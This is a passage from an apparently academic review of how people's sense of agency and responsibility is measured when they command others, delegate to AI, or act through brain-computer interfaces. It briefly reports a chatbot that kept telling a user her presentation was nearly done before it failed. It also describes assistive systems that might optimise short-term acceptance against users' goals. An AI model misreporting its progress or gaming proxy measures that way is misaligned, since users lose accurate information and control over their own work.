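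The agents estimated the interval between their press and the tone at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed orders. The commanders estimated the same interval at 475 milliseconds when they watched and 477 when they gave the orders, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference. But commanders rated their responsibility at 82%, close to the 89% they reported as free agents and twice the 41% they reported as agents under orders. Caspar and her colleagues suggest that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and answer accordingly. They may be right, but the ratings were also accurate, because the commanders had decided every shock.

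In a second experiment with 31 usable participants, commanders gave their orders by pressing a key and estimated the interval from their own press to the tone. The agent had to obey in one condition and was free to disobey in another. In a third, the computer showed the agent a random order whichever key the commander had pressed, and everyone knew this. The time estimates did not differ reliably between conditions. The ratings did, and we can compare them with the commander's actual control, calculated as the contingency between the order and the shock:

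| Condition | Commander's actual control | Commander's responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had to obey | 1 − 0 = 1 | 90% |
| The computer sent a random order | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 64% |
| The agent could disobey | about 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 | 42% |

The last contingency is approximate because it assumes that agents, who disobeyed on 32% of trials overall, disobeyed both kinds of order equally often. Even so, commanders felt more responsible when their choice had no influence than when the agent usually followed it. One likely reason is that commanders can blame a disobedient agent but not a random process. Another is that they earned money from the shocks in the random condition but not when the agent was free.

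A later study supports the first reason. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had 48 people give orders to a human, give orders to a simple robot that pressed the same buttons, or pass on the experimenter's orders to a human. Participants rated their responsibility at 86% when commanding the robot, 76% when commanding the human and 56% as intermediaries. Their time estimates, usable for only 28 people, did not differ between the three roles (Bayes factor 0.036).

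Commanders in these last two experiments may have shown the same amount of binding in every condition. They pressed a key in each one, and no condition had them only watch the same sequence, so the equal estimates do not show that they lacked binding.

### Giving an order to a computer

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer in two online experiments. In the first, participants pressed a key and heard a beep 200 to 700 milliseconds later. After a further 300 to 700 milliseconds, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right". A square on the screen moved in that direction after another 200 to 700 milliseconds. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key and the voice repeated it. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random.

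Participants knew in advance which of the three intervals they would estimate. After 40 practice trials with feedback, they estimated each one 20 times in each condition. The error in their estimates depended on the real length of the interval, so Didion and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship and analysed the residuals, the part of each error that the line did not predict.

Didion and colleagues analysed 35 people. To these participants, the interval from the press to the beep seemed shorter than predicted, the interval from the beep to the voice seemed close to the prediction, and the interval from the voice to the movement seemed longer. The researchers took this as evidence of a sense of agency over the beep but not over the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference.

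The second experiment removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. The square became a game character that won or lost ten points by moving left or right. After 18 trials, participants also rated the extent to which they had caused the character's movement in the last round, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

Among the 47 people in the analysis, the interval from the press to the voice seemed 42 milliseconds shorter than predicted (p = 0.006). The interval from the voice to the movement seemed 31 milliseconds longer, which was not reliably different from zero (p = 0.059). Choosing the direction again had no effect on the time estimates, but it had a large effect on the ratings:

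| | Space bar | Arrow key |
|---|---|---|
| Did the character move only if the participant pressed? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the press decide the direction? | No | Yes |
| Judgement of having caused the movement | Mostly low | Mostly high |
| Binding for the voice | Present | Present, no reliable difference |
| Binding for the movement | Absent | Absent, no reliable difference |

Based on the time estimates, an investigator would conclude that participants had agency over the computer's reply but not over the movement, even when they had chosen the movement's direction. Based on the ratings, the investigator would hold them responsible for the movement only if they had chosen its direction. Winning points can't explain the high ratings, because people who pressed the space bar gave low ratings whether they won or lost.

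The ratings correspond better to what participants controlled, but they do not quite answer the question, because someone who presses the space bar does cause the character to move. Participants seem to have thought the question was about direction, which is another reason to ask operators separately about starting an action and choosing it.

Time estimates may be insensitive to what a person chooses. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding did not depend on whether people could predict which effect their action would have. If so, binding is a poor way to distinguish an operator who gave a precise instruction from one who only pressed "go".

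The analysis also makes the time estimates look more informative than they are, because the residuals from a fitted line average zero over all trials. If people underestimate the first interval by 100 milliseconds and the second by 30, and the real intervals are equally long, the average error is −65 and the residuals are −35 and +35. The first interval then appears to show binding while the second does not. The actual results, −42 and +31, have this form. They show that people judged the first interval to be relatively shorter than the second, but not that binding occurred only in the first.

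Didion and colleagues report that the raw errors in the first experiment had a similar pattern, but raw errors also need a comparison condition. The first interval began with the participant's own key press and the second with a voice, and this difference can shorten estimates regardless of agency. It would have helped to include trials in which the computer spoke and moved the character without instruction.

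Didion and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple and may not represent autonomous command systems or personal assistants. Participants worked unsupervised on their own computers, and only points in a game depended on the outcome. The computer had no choice of how to carry out the order and never misunderstood it. A capable AI agent chooses its own steps and may take minutes or hours over them, which is too long for interval estimation to be useful. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues left interval estimation out of the brain-scanning part of their 2022 study because the delays of 2.5 to 6 seconds were already too long.

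### Lost authorship or an extra event

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard interpret missing binding as lost authorship, arguing that when one person decides and another acts, neither feels full agency over the result. The best evidence for this is from the agents, who pressed the same keys and heard the same tones in both conditions but estimated longer intervals under orders. Extra events cannot explain the difference, because it persisted in the second experiment, when the agent received an instruction on every trial and was sometimes free to ignore it (372 milliseconds when free and 413 when obliged to obey).

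The evidence about the people who give the orders is much weaker. Pfister's leaders and Didion's participants showed no binding, but the interval tested ran from someone else's response to its result and did not include their own action. A lack of binding between two external events does not show that the person felt no connection between their order and the result. The commanders in the first shock experiment also estimated an interval that began with another person's key press, and they spoke their orders, so they lacked the signals that come from pressing a key.

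The two experiments with computers fit the extra-event explanation. The computer's response showed binding only when no meaningless beep came before it, although the beep does not change who gave the order. But the use of residuals could also have produced this result. If three intervals seem progressively longer, the residual for the middle one is near zero. If there are only two, the residual for the earlier one must be negative.

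Whether the partner is a human or a computer might matter too. Didion and colleagues describe two experiments by Obhi and Hall in which participants pressed a key jointly with a partner to sound a tone. With a human partner, both people showed binding, although only the one who started the press reported causing the tone. With a computer partner, the same binding did not appear, but participants still reported agency when the experimenters told them they had caused the tone. This suggests that binding can extend to actions shared with another person but perhaps not to those shared with a machine, and that reports of agency depend heavily on what people learn about the cause.

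For people who give orders, the extra-event explanation is currently safer than lost authorship because it assumes nothing about what they feel. An experiment could separate the two explanations by measuring the whole interval from the order to the result. Participants would either perform the last step themselves or have a machine perform it, with or without a meaningless beep in between, and with the same total delay. If the beep alone weakens binding, the number of events matters. If the machine weakens binding even when the events and delays match, the case for lost authorship becomes much stronger.

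### Authorising an attack

When an operator approves a machine's proposal, the approval may be the last human act, so the problem of an extra event does not arise in the same way. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, with 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels playing drone operators. A radar grid showed 100 groups of ten allies and, on two-thirds of trials, one enemy. The cadet chose whether to attack. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die, but an attack might kill allies close to the target.

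In the difficult trials, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk, each with a 10% to 50% chance of being lost. With 20 allies at 20% risk, the expected loss is four, so attacking is better than losing five. At 30% risk the expected loss is six, so it is better not to attack. The other trials were easy because there was no enemy or no ally within range.

The level of support varied between blocks. At the lowest level, cadets could display a blue boundary around the enemy to judge distances. The next level added a 12-step scale of the risk to allies, and the highest replaced the scale with a yes-or-no recommendation based on expected losses. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after cadets confirmed their choice, and they estimated the interval. At the end of each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

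Average responsibility fell from 84 with the boundary to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, although the drop from 72 to 59 was not statistically reliable. Binding did not differ between the three levels (p = 0.50). Salatino and colleagues suggest that the levels may have been too similar to affect the feeling of agency.

A simpler explanation is that the time estimates concerned the tone rather than the attacks. The tone followed every decision, including decisions not to attack, and the cadets never saw what their decisions had caused. They were timing the gap between a key press and a tone, which was the same whatever support they had. Binding might have stayed constant even if they had felt no agency over the attacks.

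Cadets made the final decision at every level, so the 25-point fall in their ratings does not reflect a loss of authority. The machine did not change their decisions much either. The share of choices with the lowest expected losses was 94%, 93% and 96%, and only the difference between the last two was reliable. But the machine always recommended the option with the lower expected loss, except in the one case where the two were equal. A cadet who followed it blindly would therefore have pressed the same keys as one who worked out the risk, and neither measure could distinguish between them.

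Binding was weaker in the difficult trials (119 milliseconds) than in the easy ones (147 and 146 milliseconds). However, the program had not spread the three delays evenly across the types of trial, and Salatino and colleagues warn that this could have produced the difference. This does not affect the comparison between levels of support, because every block contained the same mix of delays.

The same team's follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), reports that implicit agency increased in difficult trials, the opposite of the earlier result. Responsibility ratings fell again when participants worked with either of two AI systems. The drop in responsibility ratings is therefore a more dependable finding than the change in implicit agency.

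Results from officer cadets may not generalise to other operators. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) reports that cadets had a weaker implicit sense of agency than civilians when disobeying orders, so they may also respond differently from civilians when overruling a machine.

### Delegating to AI

Experiments on delegation to AI mostly record what people do and whom they hold responsible, not how they perceive time. According to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. People cheated more often when they could delegate the act to an AI, and most readily when they only had to give it a goal.

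This resembles the contrast between the space bar and the arrow key, because in both cases a vague instruction made it easier for people to disown the result. But more cheating doesn't show that people felt less agency, since they may have felt fully in control and merely expected to escape blame.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* gives some reason to suspect this. Participants who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the other person, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. The second finding is only a correlation, so people may have delegated because they thought the AI would be responsible, or may have held it responsible afterwards to excuse themselves. Either way, a low rating of their own responsibility by someone who chose to delegate isn't evidence that they had little control.

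Designers could encourage people to think about what they are asking for. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis argues for interfaces that make it harder to hide behind the machine. Didion and colleagues recommend adding "friction", small obstacles that make users stop and consider their responsibility. Such designs might well raise ratings of responsibility, but they would increase actual control only if users changed or withdrew some instructions as a result, which an experimenter could count.

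People who use AI every day may report that it increases their agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Many felt more capable of shaping their lives, and the chatbot's mistakes did little to change this. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation, and it failed ten hours before the meeting after repeatedly telling her the work was nearly done. She kept using it because she valued what it had done for her overall.

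Beacock and colleagues distinguish this sense of capacity from the feeling of controlling a particular action. The business owner felt more capable in general but had no control over whether the presentation was finished. A question such as "Does the system make you feel more in control?" would mix up the two.

The description of the system can also affect the answer. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment by Petersen and Almor on how people assign responsibility when an AI causes harm. People answered differently depending on whether the text said that "Dr. AI advised" something or that someone had used an AI system to advise. The wording had less effect on people familiar with such systems. Experienced operators may therefore be less influenced by it, but a fair comparison between two systems should still describe both in the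 same terms.

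## Testing people who act through a brain-computer interface

In the experiments so far, people gave instructions by pressing a key or speaking. Someone using a brain-computer interface can give an instruction without moving, which removes the event that most of the measurements rely on. People feel a key press as they make it and rarely make one by accident, and a computer can time it precisely. With an interface that decodes imagined movement, a program compares the user's brain signals with patterns it learned during training and scores them several times a second. The device moves when the score crosses a threshold.

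### What changes in the procedure

The action could begin when the user starts to attempt or imagine the movement, when the score crosses the threshold, or when the device moves. These moments can be far apart. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes a man with tetraplegia who had electrodes in his motor cortex and years of practice. After a signal to start, his score took an average of 1.2 seconds to cross the threshold, with a standard deviation of about half a second. The device responded about 70 milliseconds after that.

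Participants can only time something they notice, so it is safest to ask them about the device's movement and to record both the threshold crossing and the movement on every trial. Participants who count from their own mental effort instead will include the machine's delay in their estimates. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) used a robotic hand that moved about 110 milliseconds after the program detected a command. If a tone followed the robot's key press by 100 milliseconds, someone counting from the detection would experience an interval of about 210 milliseconds instead of the intended 100.

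The experimenter also has to check that the user's muscles stay still. A small twitch would restore some of the bodily feedback that the interface is supposed to bypass, and it might trigger the device. Caspar and colleagues recorded from a forearm muscle that bends the fingers, and discarded about two of each participant's 60 trials because the muscle was active before the robotic hand moved. They watched for movements of the thumb and the left arm only by eye, so they could not rule them out.

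False triggers, in which the device moves although the user did not mean it to, are a more serious problem because they reduce actual control. During training, the program usually sorts equal numbers of periods of imagined movement and rest. The hit rate is the share of imagined movements that it detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of rest periods that it mistakes for movements. Contingency, the measure of actual control, then follows directly from the decoder's accuracy:

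accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

contingency = hit rate − false-alarm rate = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 75% means a contingency of 0.5, and an accuracy of 60% means a contingency of only 0.2. At 50%, the user has no control.

This calculation only works when the experimenter knows what the user was trying to do. In most agency experiments, participants act whenever they like, so the experimenter can't tell whether a given movement was a false trigger. Asking participants afterwards doesn't solve this, because their answer is itself a judgement of agency. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, avoided this problem with the same implanted man by asking him to close his hand only during certain periods. His hand closed on 89.2% of these requests. To estimate false triggers, they shifted the periods to random times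 and found a closing in 8.1% of them. The contingency is about 0.89 − 0.08 = 0.81, or somewhat higher if he intended some of the unrequested closings.

### A robotic hand moved by imagined movement

Caspar and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first of two studies and excluded three because of muscle activity, leaving 27. Participants first pressed a key with their right index finger and estimated the interval between the press and a tone, 60 times. They next spent about half an hour learning to control the robotic hand by imagining a movement of their own right hand, while an EEG cap recorded their brain activity. They then repeated the estimation task with the robotic hand pressing the key. After each estimate, they rated the robotic hand's movement from 0 (it moved on its own) to 10 (it moved according to their will).

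The average estimates for the two hands did not differ reliably, and the Bayes factor of 0.207 means that the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference. Caspar and colleagues concluded that the missing feedback from the muscles had not reduced the feeling of agency. But the estimates at the shortest and longest delays did differ:

| Delay between key press and tone | Own hand | Robotic hand | Difference |
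|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 210 ms | 290 ms | +80 ms |
| Longest | 624 ms | 541 ms | −83 ms |
| Average of the two | 417 ms | 415.5 ms | −1.5 ms |

The feeling of agency was lower with the interface at the shortest delay and higher at the longest, with no reliable difference at the middle delay. The two differences are almost equal in size, so they nearly cancel in the average. Testing only the shortest delay would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the longest.

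It is unclear whether the longest delay was 700 or 900 milliseconds. Caspar and colleagues give the delays as 100, 500 and 900 milliseconds when describing their method, but as 100, 400 and 700 in most of the analysis. The shorter set seems more likely, because the robotic finger held the key down for 900 milliseconds so that the tone would always sound before the finger lifted, and a tone at 900 milliseconds would have coincided with the lift. The uncertainty affects the calculated underestimation of the longest interval, but not the comparison between the hands, provided that both had the same delays.

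Caspar and colleagues suggest that agency may work differently for biological and non-biological movements. A simpler explanation is central tendency, in which estimates shift toward the middle of the range when people are less sure of the intervals. Between the shortest and longest delays, estimates rose by 414 milliseconds for the person's own hand but only 251 for the robotic one. Participants may have been less sure with the robotic hand because they always used it last and found it tiring. They rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10 after using it and 3.1 after using their own hand. The machine's 110-millisecond delay can't explain the pattern, since counting it would have lengthened the estimates at every delay.

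The equal averages are also weaker evidence for a normal feeling of agency than the Bayes factor suggests. The study had no condition in which the robotic hand pressed the key by itself, so it is unknown whether imagining the movement produced any binding. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that another condition would have lengthened an already exhausting session. They rely instead on other studies in which people's own presses produced binding. But tired participants who pay less attention to time may also give shorter estimates, which could have hidden weaker binding with the robotic hand.

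Participants whose brain signals the program classified more accurately gave higher ratings of their control over the hand, even though they never learned their accuracy. Accuracy accounted for about a fifth of the differences in ratings between people (a standardised coefficient of 0.44). Caspar and colleagues had deliberately kept participants whose accuracy was no better than chance, which gave them a wide range of control to compare. The ratings did not predict the time estimates from trial to trial.

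In the second study, 30 new people trained on two consecutive days and used only the robotic hand. Accuracy again predicted their ratings of control, though less strongly (0.30). This time, the more control participants reported, the shorter they judged the interval to be. But the correlation was only −0.11, so ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in time estimates. The analysis pooled about 3,200 trials from only 26 people, because a programming error had spoiled the delays for the other four. Someone who habitually gave high ratings and short estimates would contribute to the correlation even if the two were unrelated within that person's own trials.

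Participants' time estimates rose much less than the real delays. They judged the three delays, given here as 100, 400 and 700 milliseconds, to be 443, 529 and 575 milliseconds. An extra 600 milliseconds of delay raised their estimates by only 132 milliseconds, which makes a small effect of agency hard to detect. Average decoder accuracy rose from 59.5% on the first day to 61.7% on the second, or from a contingency of 0.19 to 0.23 by the formula above. Neither the ratings of control nor the time estimates changed reliably, and such a small improvement in accuracy would be hard to notice.

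### Imagining a movement or looking at a light

On the comparator account, brain-computer interfaces that don't require the user to imagine a movement should produce a weaker sense of agency, because there is no predicted movement. Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues tested this in *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements*, using virtual reality and people who had never used a brain-computer interface. They analysed data from 29 women after excluding 11 others for whom the decoder had not reached 75% accuracy.

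Participants saw a virtual body in place of their own and spent a minute moving its right arm with their real one. They then kept still while the virtual arm reached for one of two buttons. In one condition, the arm moved when they imagined pressing the button. In another, one button flickered 7.5 times a second and the other 9.4, and the arm moved when participants looked at the correct one. The program detected where they were looking from activity in the visual cortex, which follows the rate of the flicker. In the comparison condition, the arm moved by itself and participants only watched.

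Agency ratings were highest for imagined movement, lower for looking at the light and lowest for watching. The difference between the two interfaces was less certain (p = 0.041) than the difference between either of them and watching (p < 0.001). At the end, 22 of the 29 participants ranked the conditions in this order. The comparator account fits the ranking, but it doesn't explain why looking at a light led to higher ratings than watching. Knowing that their gaze was making the arm move was probably enough to raise participants' ratings.

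Sometimes the virtual arm knocked an object off the table. Participants felt more responsible for the accident if they had moved the arm by imagining the movement. If they had moved it by looking, they felt no more responsible than if they had only watched, even though the arm would not have moved without their command. Because nobody had intended to break anything, the ratings measured how people felt about a side effect, not whether they had controlled the reach. An investigator who relied on these ratings would treat the user of the visual interface as a bystander.

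Nierula and colleagues also examined the brain rhythm that weakens when people prepare or imagine a movement, in the 18 participants with suitable recordings. The more the rhythm weakened, the more agency people reported across the three conditions, but not within any single condition. The overall correlation probably arose because imagining a movement both weakened the rhythm and raised the ratings. Within the imagery condition, a weaker rhythm went with a stronger feeling of responsibility. This is better evidence of a link, but it doesn't show which affects the other.

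### One man with an implant

The most detailed evidence comes from the man with tetraplegia. A spinal cord injury had left him unable to move his hands, and surgeons had placed 96 electrodes in the part of his left motor cortex that controls his right hand. A program decoded the movement he attempted, and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to carry it out. This let experimenters make his hand perform a movement he had not commanded, or block one he had commanded.

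In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues asked the participant to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. He could not see his real hand, but a screen above it showed a virtual one. In half of the trials, the feedback was congruent, so it matched the decoded command. In the rest, the virtual hand, the real hand or both made the opposite movement. When only one hand gave feedback, the other was neutral, so either the virtual hand stayed still or the stimulation did not move the real hand. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement.

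| What he saw | What he felt | Trials in which he said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | Neutral | 93.8% |
| Opposite | Neutral | 5.2% |
| Neutral | Congruent | 97.5% |
| Neutral | Opposite | 8.8% |
| Congruent | Congruent | 100% |
| Opposite | Congruent | 68.9% |
| Congruent | Opposite | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

His judgements were very accurate when the feedback was consistent. When sight and feeling conflicted, feeling influenced his judgements more. Serino and colleagues point out that researchers can seldom test this, because a person's commands, movements and sensations normally go together. Users of EEG interfaces keep their own hands still and feel no movement to compare with what they see, so the finding that feeling matters more than sight may not apply to them.

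In some conflict trials, his real hand did the opposite of what he had commanded. He claimed the movement in 8.8% of these trials when the screen showed nothing useful, and in 52.2% when it showed the movement he had commanded. A display could therefore raise an operator's judgement of agency without making the machine follow commands any better.

Serino and colleagues kept 846 of 1,408 trials. They included only trials in which the decoder recognised the requested movement for at least 600 milliseconds, and they dropped 128 trials from a session in which the participant reported trouble controlling the interface and no sense of agency. These exclusions make sense for studying how feedback affects agency over a correctly decoded command, but they removed many of the device's failures, so the percentages don't measure how often he felt in control when using it.

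He also felt more agency in trials where the decoder gave a stronger reading of the requested movement. Once the sleeve moved his hand, however, activity in his motor cortex came to resemble the movement the sleeve was producing more than the one he intended, so congruent feedback raised both the decoder's reading and his judgement of agency. When Serino and colleagues removed this effect by comparing trials with identical feedback, the relationship remained reliable in only one of the two conflict conditions. The relationship therefore does not establish that feeling in control makes people better at using the interface. When measuring a user's contribution, it is safer to use the decoder's output from before the device moves.

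### When he intended and when he moved

Noel and colleagues used the clock method with the same man. He held a ball, and closing his hand on it produced a tone 300 milliseconds later. In separate blocks, they moved his hand without his intending it, decoded his intention but did not move his hand, or left out the tone. After each trial, he reported when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved or when he had heard the tone.

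The table gives his reports relative to the actual movement, or to the time when it would have started:

| Event reported | Intention and movement both present | Only one of them present | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | −597 ms | −796 ms | 199 ms later |
| Movement | −526 ms | −355 ms | 171 ms earlier |
| Gap between them | 71 ms | 441 ms | 370 ms shorter |

Noel and colleagues call this a new form of intentional binding, between an intention and an action. The effect is far larger than the 61 milliseconds of binding between a key press and a tone in the 2002 clock experiment. In the complete sequence, the participant placed the tone 314 milliseconds after the movement, which was almost exactly right. An experimenter who looked only for the usual shortening of the interval between action and outcome would therefore have found little binding.

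Two features of the data make the 370 milliseconds hard to interpret. He judged movements and tones to have happened about half a second earlier than they did, perhaps because his injury or his long use of the interface had changed how he experienced their timing. Subtracting one condition from another removes that error only if it is the same in both. The shift in the reported time of the intention is also less certain than the shift for the movement, because the two reports it depends on had uncertainties of 79 and 129 milliseconds. When his hand did not move, he had to time his intention without a movement to refer to, and he may normally work out when he intended something partly from when it happened.

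His reports of intention and movement were also closer together in trials where the decoder's output was strong. A tester could use this result if it showed that binding increases with control, but differences between the conditions could explain much of it. Noel and colleagues pooled trials from the different conditions for this analysis. Without a movement, the decoder's output dropped sooner and he reported the intention earlier, so many of the trials with weak output may have had no movement.

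Recordings from the motor cortex gave some independent support for his reports. On average, activity there started to rise 14 milliseconds after he said he had formed the intention, although the method was only precise to about 120 milliseconds. The firing of eight of 66 individual neurons correlated with the reported time, compared with about three expected by chance at the threshold used, so a few neurons may track the experience, but most do not.

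### Brain rhythms before the movement

Bertoni and colleagues looked for a sign of agency that appears before the person gets any feedback. They reanalysed the two earlier sets of recordings from the same man, starting with the trials in which sight and feeling conflicted, where his answers were least predictable. The phase of a rhythm of about 8 cycles per second in his motor cortex predicted his answers in these trials. Phase is the point a rhythm has reached in its cycle, in this case about a quarter of a second before the movement. The phase when he claimed the movement tended to be roughly opposite to the phase when he disowned it. The strength of the rhythm did not predict his answers.

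The same phase appeared in the clock experiment when he judged a voluntary movement to have happened relatively early. Bertoni and colleagues treat early reports as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency, because his reports were early by a median of 498 milliseconds for voluntary movements and 384 milliseconds for involuntary ones. The phase did not predict his reports of involuntary movements, which suggests that it was not simply affecting his attention to the clock. Bertoni and colleagues recognise that researchers still need to validate this kind of time shift as a measure of agency.

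Opposite phases of an 8 Hz rhythm are only about 63 milliseconds apart. An experimenter who doesn't know the time of the device's movement to within a few tens of milliseconds would mix them up, which is another reason to log the device's latency on every trial.

To see whether the finding held for other people, Bertoni and colleagues had 30 healthy participants close a virtual hand by imagining squeezing their own. An EEG cap recorded their brain activity, and they rated from 1 to 9 how far they had generated each movement. The ratings were related to the phase of a similar rhythm before the movement, over the motor cortex and an adjacent area involved in planning movement. The results were similar when another 10 people lifted a finger while a virtual finger moved at varying times.

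The analysis of the 30 people used only trials in which, unknown to them, the virtual hand closed on a timer. They had no control over the hand in these trials, so the rhythm can't have been tracking actual control, but it did predict differences in how the movement felt. Bertoni and colleagues note that they observed only a correlation, and that showing a causal role would require changing the rhythm directly.

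The researchers did not try the clock method with the healthy participants. A virtual hand and a clock are both on a screen, so timing one against the other might reveal nothing about the participant's own action. A real hand movement would have to follow the decoded command, and they thought it hardly feasible to induce one that felt natural in healthy people. The first objection also applies to the robotic hand, because its key press and the tone both happen outside the participant's body.

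### What one participant can show

These three sets of results come from one man, and Bertoni and colleagues reused data from the other two teams' experiments, so the agreement among the results is not a replication. The findings about him are fairly secure because he completed hundreds of trials. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as that people can feel agency over a movement only when their own nerves carry the command to the muscles.

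Results from one participant can't show how common his experience is or how large the effects would be in other people. He had used the interface for more than 800 hours by the first experiment. He could recognise the movements the sleeve produced without seeing his hand, despite having lost most of the sensation in it, and his injury may have changed how his brain handles movement. A new user with a worse decoder might rely much more on the screen. The p-values cover only how his answers would vary over more trials, so they don't account for differences between people.

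### When the decoder has help

Many interfaces now put software between the decoded command and the device. A program may predict the user's goal and steer a robotic arm towards it, or a language model may turn uncertain brain signals into a fluent sentence. Nagarajan (2026) warns in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* that better performance can then hide the user's loss of control. If the arm reaches the cup mostly because the program steered it there, the task score rises even though the user contributed less.

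For a device that moves left or right, we can calculate the user's contribution. If decoder accuracy is a, changing the intended direction changes the decoded command by 2a − 1 of the full amount, on average. In shared control, only 1 − α of that change reaches the device, so the user's control for a given machine command is:

control = (1 − α) × (2a − 1)

| Invented interface | Decoder accuracy | Machine's weight | User's control |
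|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 80% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Same decoder with help | 80% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Better decoder with more help | 90% | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The last interface has the best decoder and probably the smoothest movements, but it gives its user a third as much control as the first. Reporting only decoder accuracy, or only how often the arm reached the target, would hide this difference.

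Nagarajan proposes that experimenters keep the decoded brain signals constant and change only the assistance, for example by comparing the decoder alone with the decoder plus automatic completion. They could do this by replaying recorded signals through both versions. Replaying signals from rest periods as well would show how often the machine reaches the goal with no command from the user. But users respond to what the device does, and activity in the implanted man's motor cortex changed as soon as his hand moved. A replay is therefore reliable only up to the first feedback, and live comparisons have to cover the rest. Nagarajan also suggests counting how often users override the system, timing their corrections and testing them again after reducing the assistance.

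*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* is a proposal and contains no new measurements. It cites a 2026 study in which Douglas and colleagues compared robots with different levels of autonomy. More automation reduced users' workload and made the robots easier to use, but shared control better preserved reliability and users' agency, especially when the decoding was uncertain. This result supports measuring agency alongside performance, but it doesn't show how much each user's commands contributed to the outcome.

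Assistance that adapts over time could make the problem worse. Nagarajan uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for a system that learns to improve short-term signs of success, such as speed or quick acceptance, while some longer-term goal of the user suffers. For example, a system might offer suggestions more readily because its user seldom rejects them, even if the user has stopped rejecting them out of fatigue. To test for this, an experimenter must specify the user's longer-term goal in advance, then check whether the short-term measure improves and progress toward that goal declines as the assistance changes.

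With language prediction, the loss may be concentrated in the messages that matter most to the user. Suppose that a language model expects 80% of the words someone wants to write and does not expect the other 20%:

| Invented speller | Decoder alone | Decoder with language model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected words written correctly | 70% | 95% |
| Unexpected words written correctly | 70% | 40% |
| All words written correctly | 70% | 84% |

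Overall accuracy rises by 14 points, but users become much less able to write anything surprising. Asking them whether they endorse the finished sentence may not reveal this, because they can easily accept a fluent sentence that is close to what they meant. An experimenter could instead ask them to write sentences to which the model assigns a low probability, such as a refusal where most people would agree, and count how many come out as intended.

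## Cases where felt control and actual control come apart

Asking users of an assisted speller to write unlikely sentences tests whether they control the device, because users who merely approve its output will fail. Ratings and time judgements would also have to separate users who have control from those who don't. They can indicate control in people who lack it or miss it in people who have it. Experiments can reveal these errors by changing either felt or actual control while the other stays the same, but most raise and lower both together.

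### Feeling in control of a recording

The simplest way to remove actual control is to fake the device. In a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, van Acken (2012) led six students to believe that they could move a virtual hand by imagining its movement. They wore an EEG cap, and a towel covered their real hands. On each trial, a voice named a gesture, "okay" or "thumbs-up", and the virtual hand made it a few seconds later. The computer played a prepared animation whatever the students imagined. In 6 of the 60 trials in each session, it showed the wrong gesture to imitate decoding errors.

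The hand moved 2.5 seconds after the voice in one session and 5.5 seconds after it in the other. On seven-point scales, the students rated how much control they had and how much they had willed the movement. The two ratings together averaged 5.0 with the shorter delay and 4.3 with the longer one. Four students said afterwards that they had believed they were controlling the hand. Another had slight doubts, because the hand had performed no worse when the student nearly dozed off. The sixth claimed to have spotted the trick halfway through the first session, but had given a rating of 5 after that session and 3 after the next.

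The animated hand made the requested gesture in 90% of trials whether or not the student imagined it, so the contingency between imagining the gesture and seeing it was 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A real decoder that chose the right gesture 75% of the time would give its user some control but make more visible mistakes than the fake one. The deception worked because a voice told the students which gesture to imagine. If they had secretly chosen it themselves, the animation would have matched their choice only about half the time.

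The study shows that people with no control can give ratings above the middle of the scale. It was very small and had no condition with a working interface, so it can't show how much higher the ratings would have been with real control.

This experiment was modeled on the study by Wegner and colleagues in which a person standing behind the participant supplied the arms. Wegner's theory explains why both tricks work. People feel that they caused an event if they thought of it shortly beforehand, the event matches the thought, and they see no other likely cause. A thought can meet all three conditions without causing the event. The fake interface met the third condition better because nobody was standing behind the students. The students also gave higher ratings than Wegner's participants, but van Acken later withdrew the statistical tests of this difference because the data did not meet the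 tests' assumptions.

An earlier sham interface had a similar effect. According to van Acken, Lynn and colleagues (2010) asked people to move an object on a screen as often as possible through a brain-computer interface that did not work. The object followed a preset path, but participants reported moving it deliberately. This is weaker evidence than the ratings of the virtual hand, because Lynn and colleagues had no measure of when participants were trying to move the object and did not ask directly about agency.

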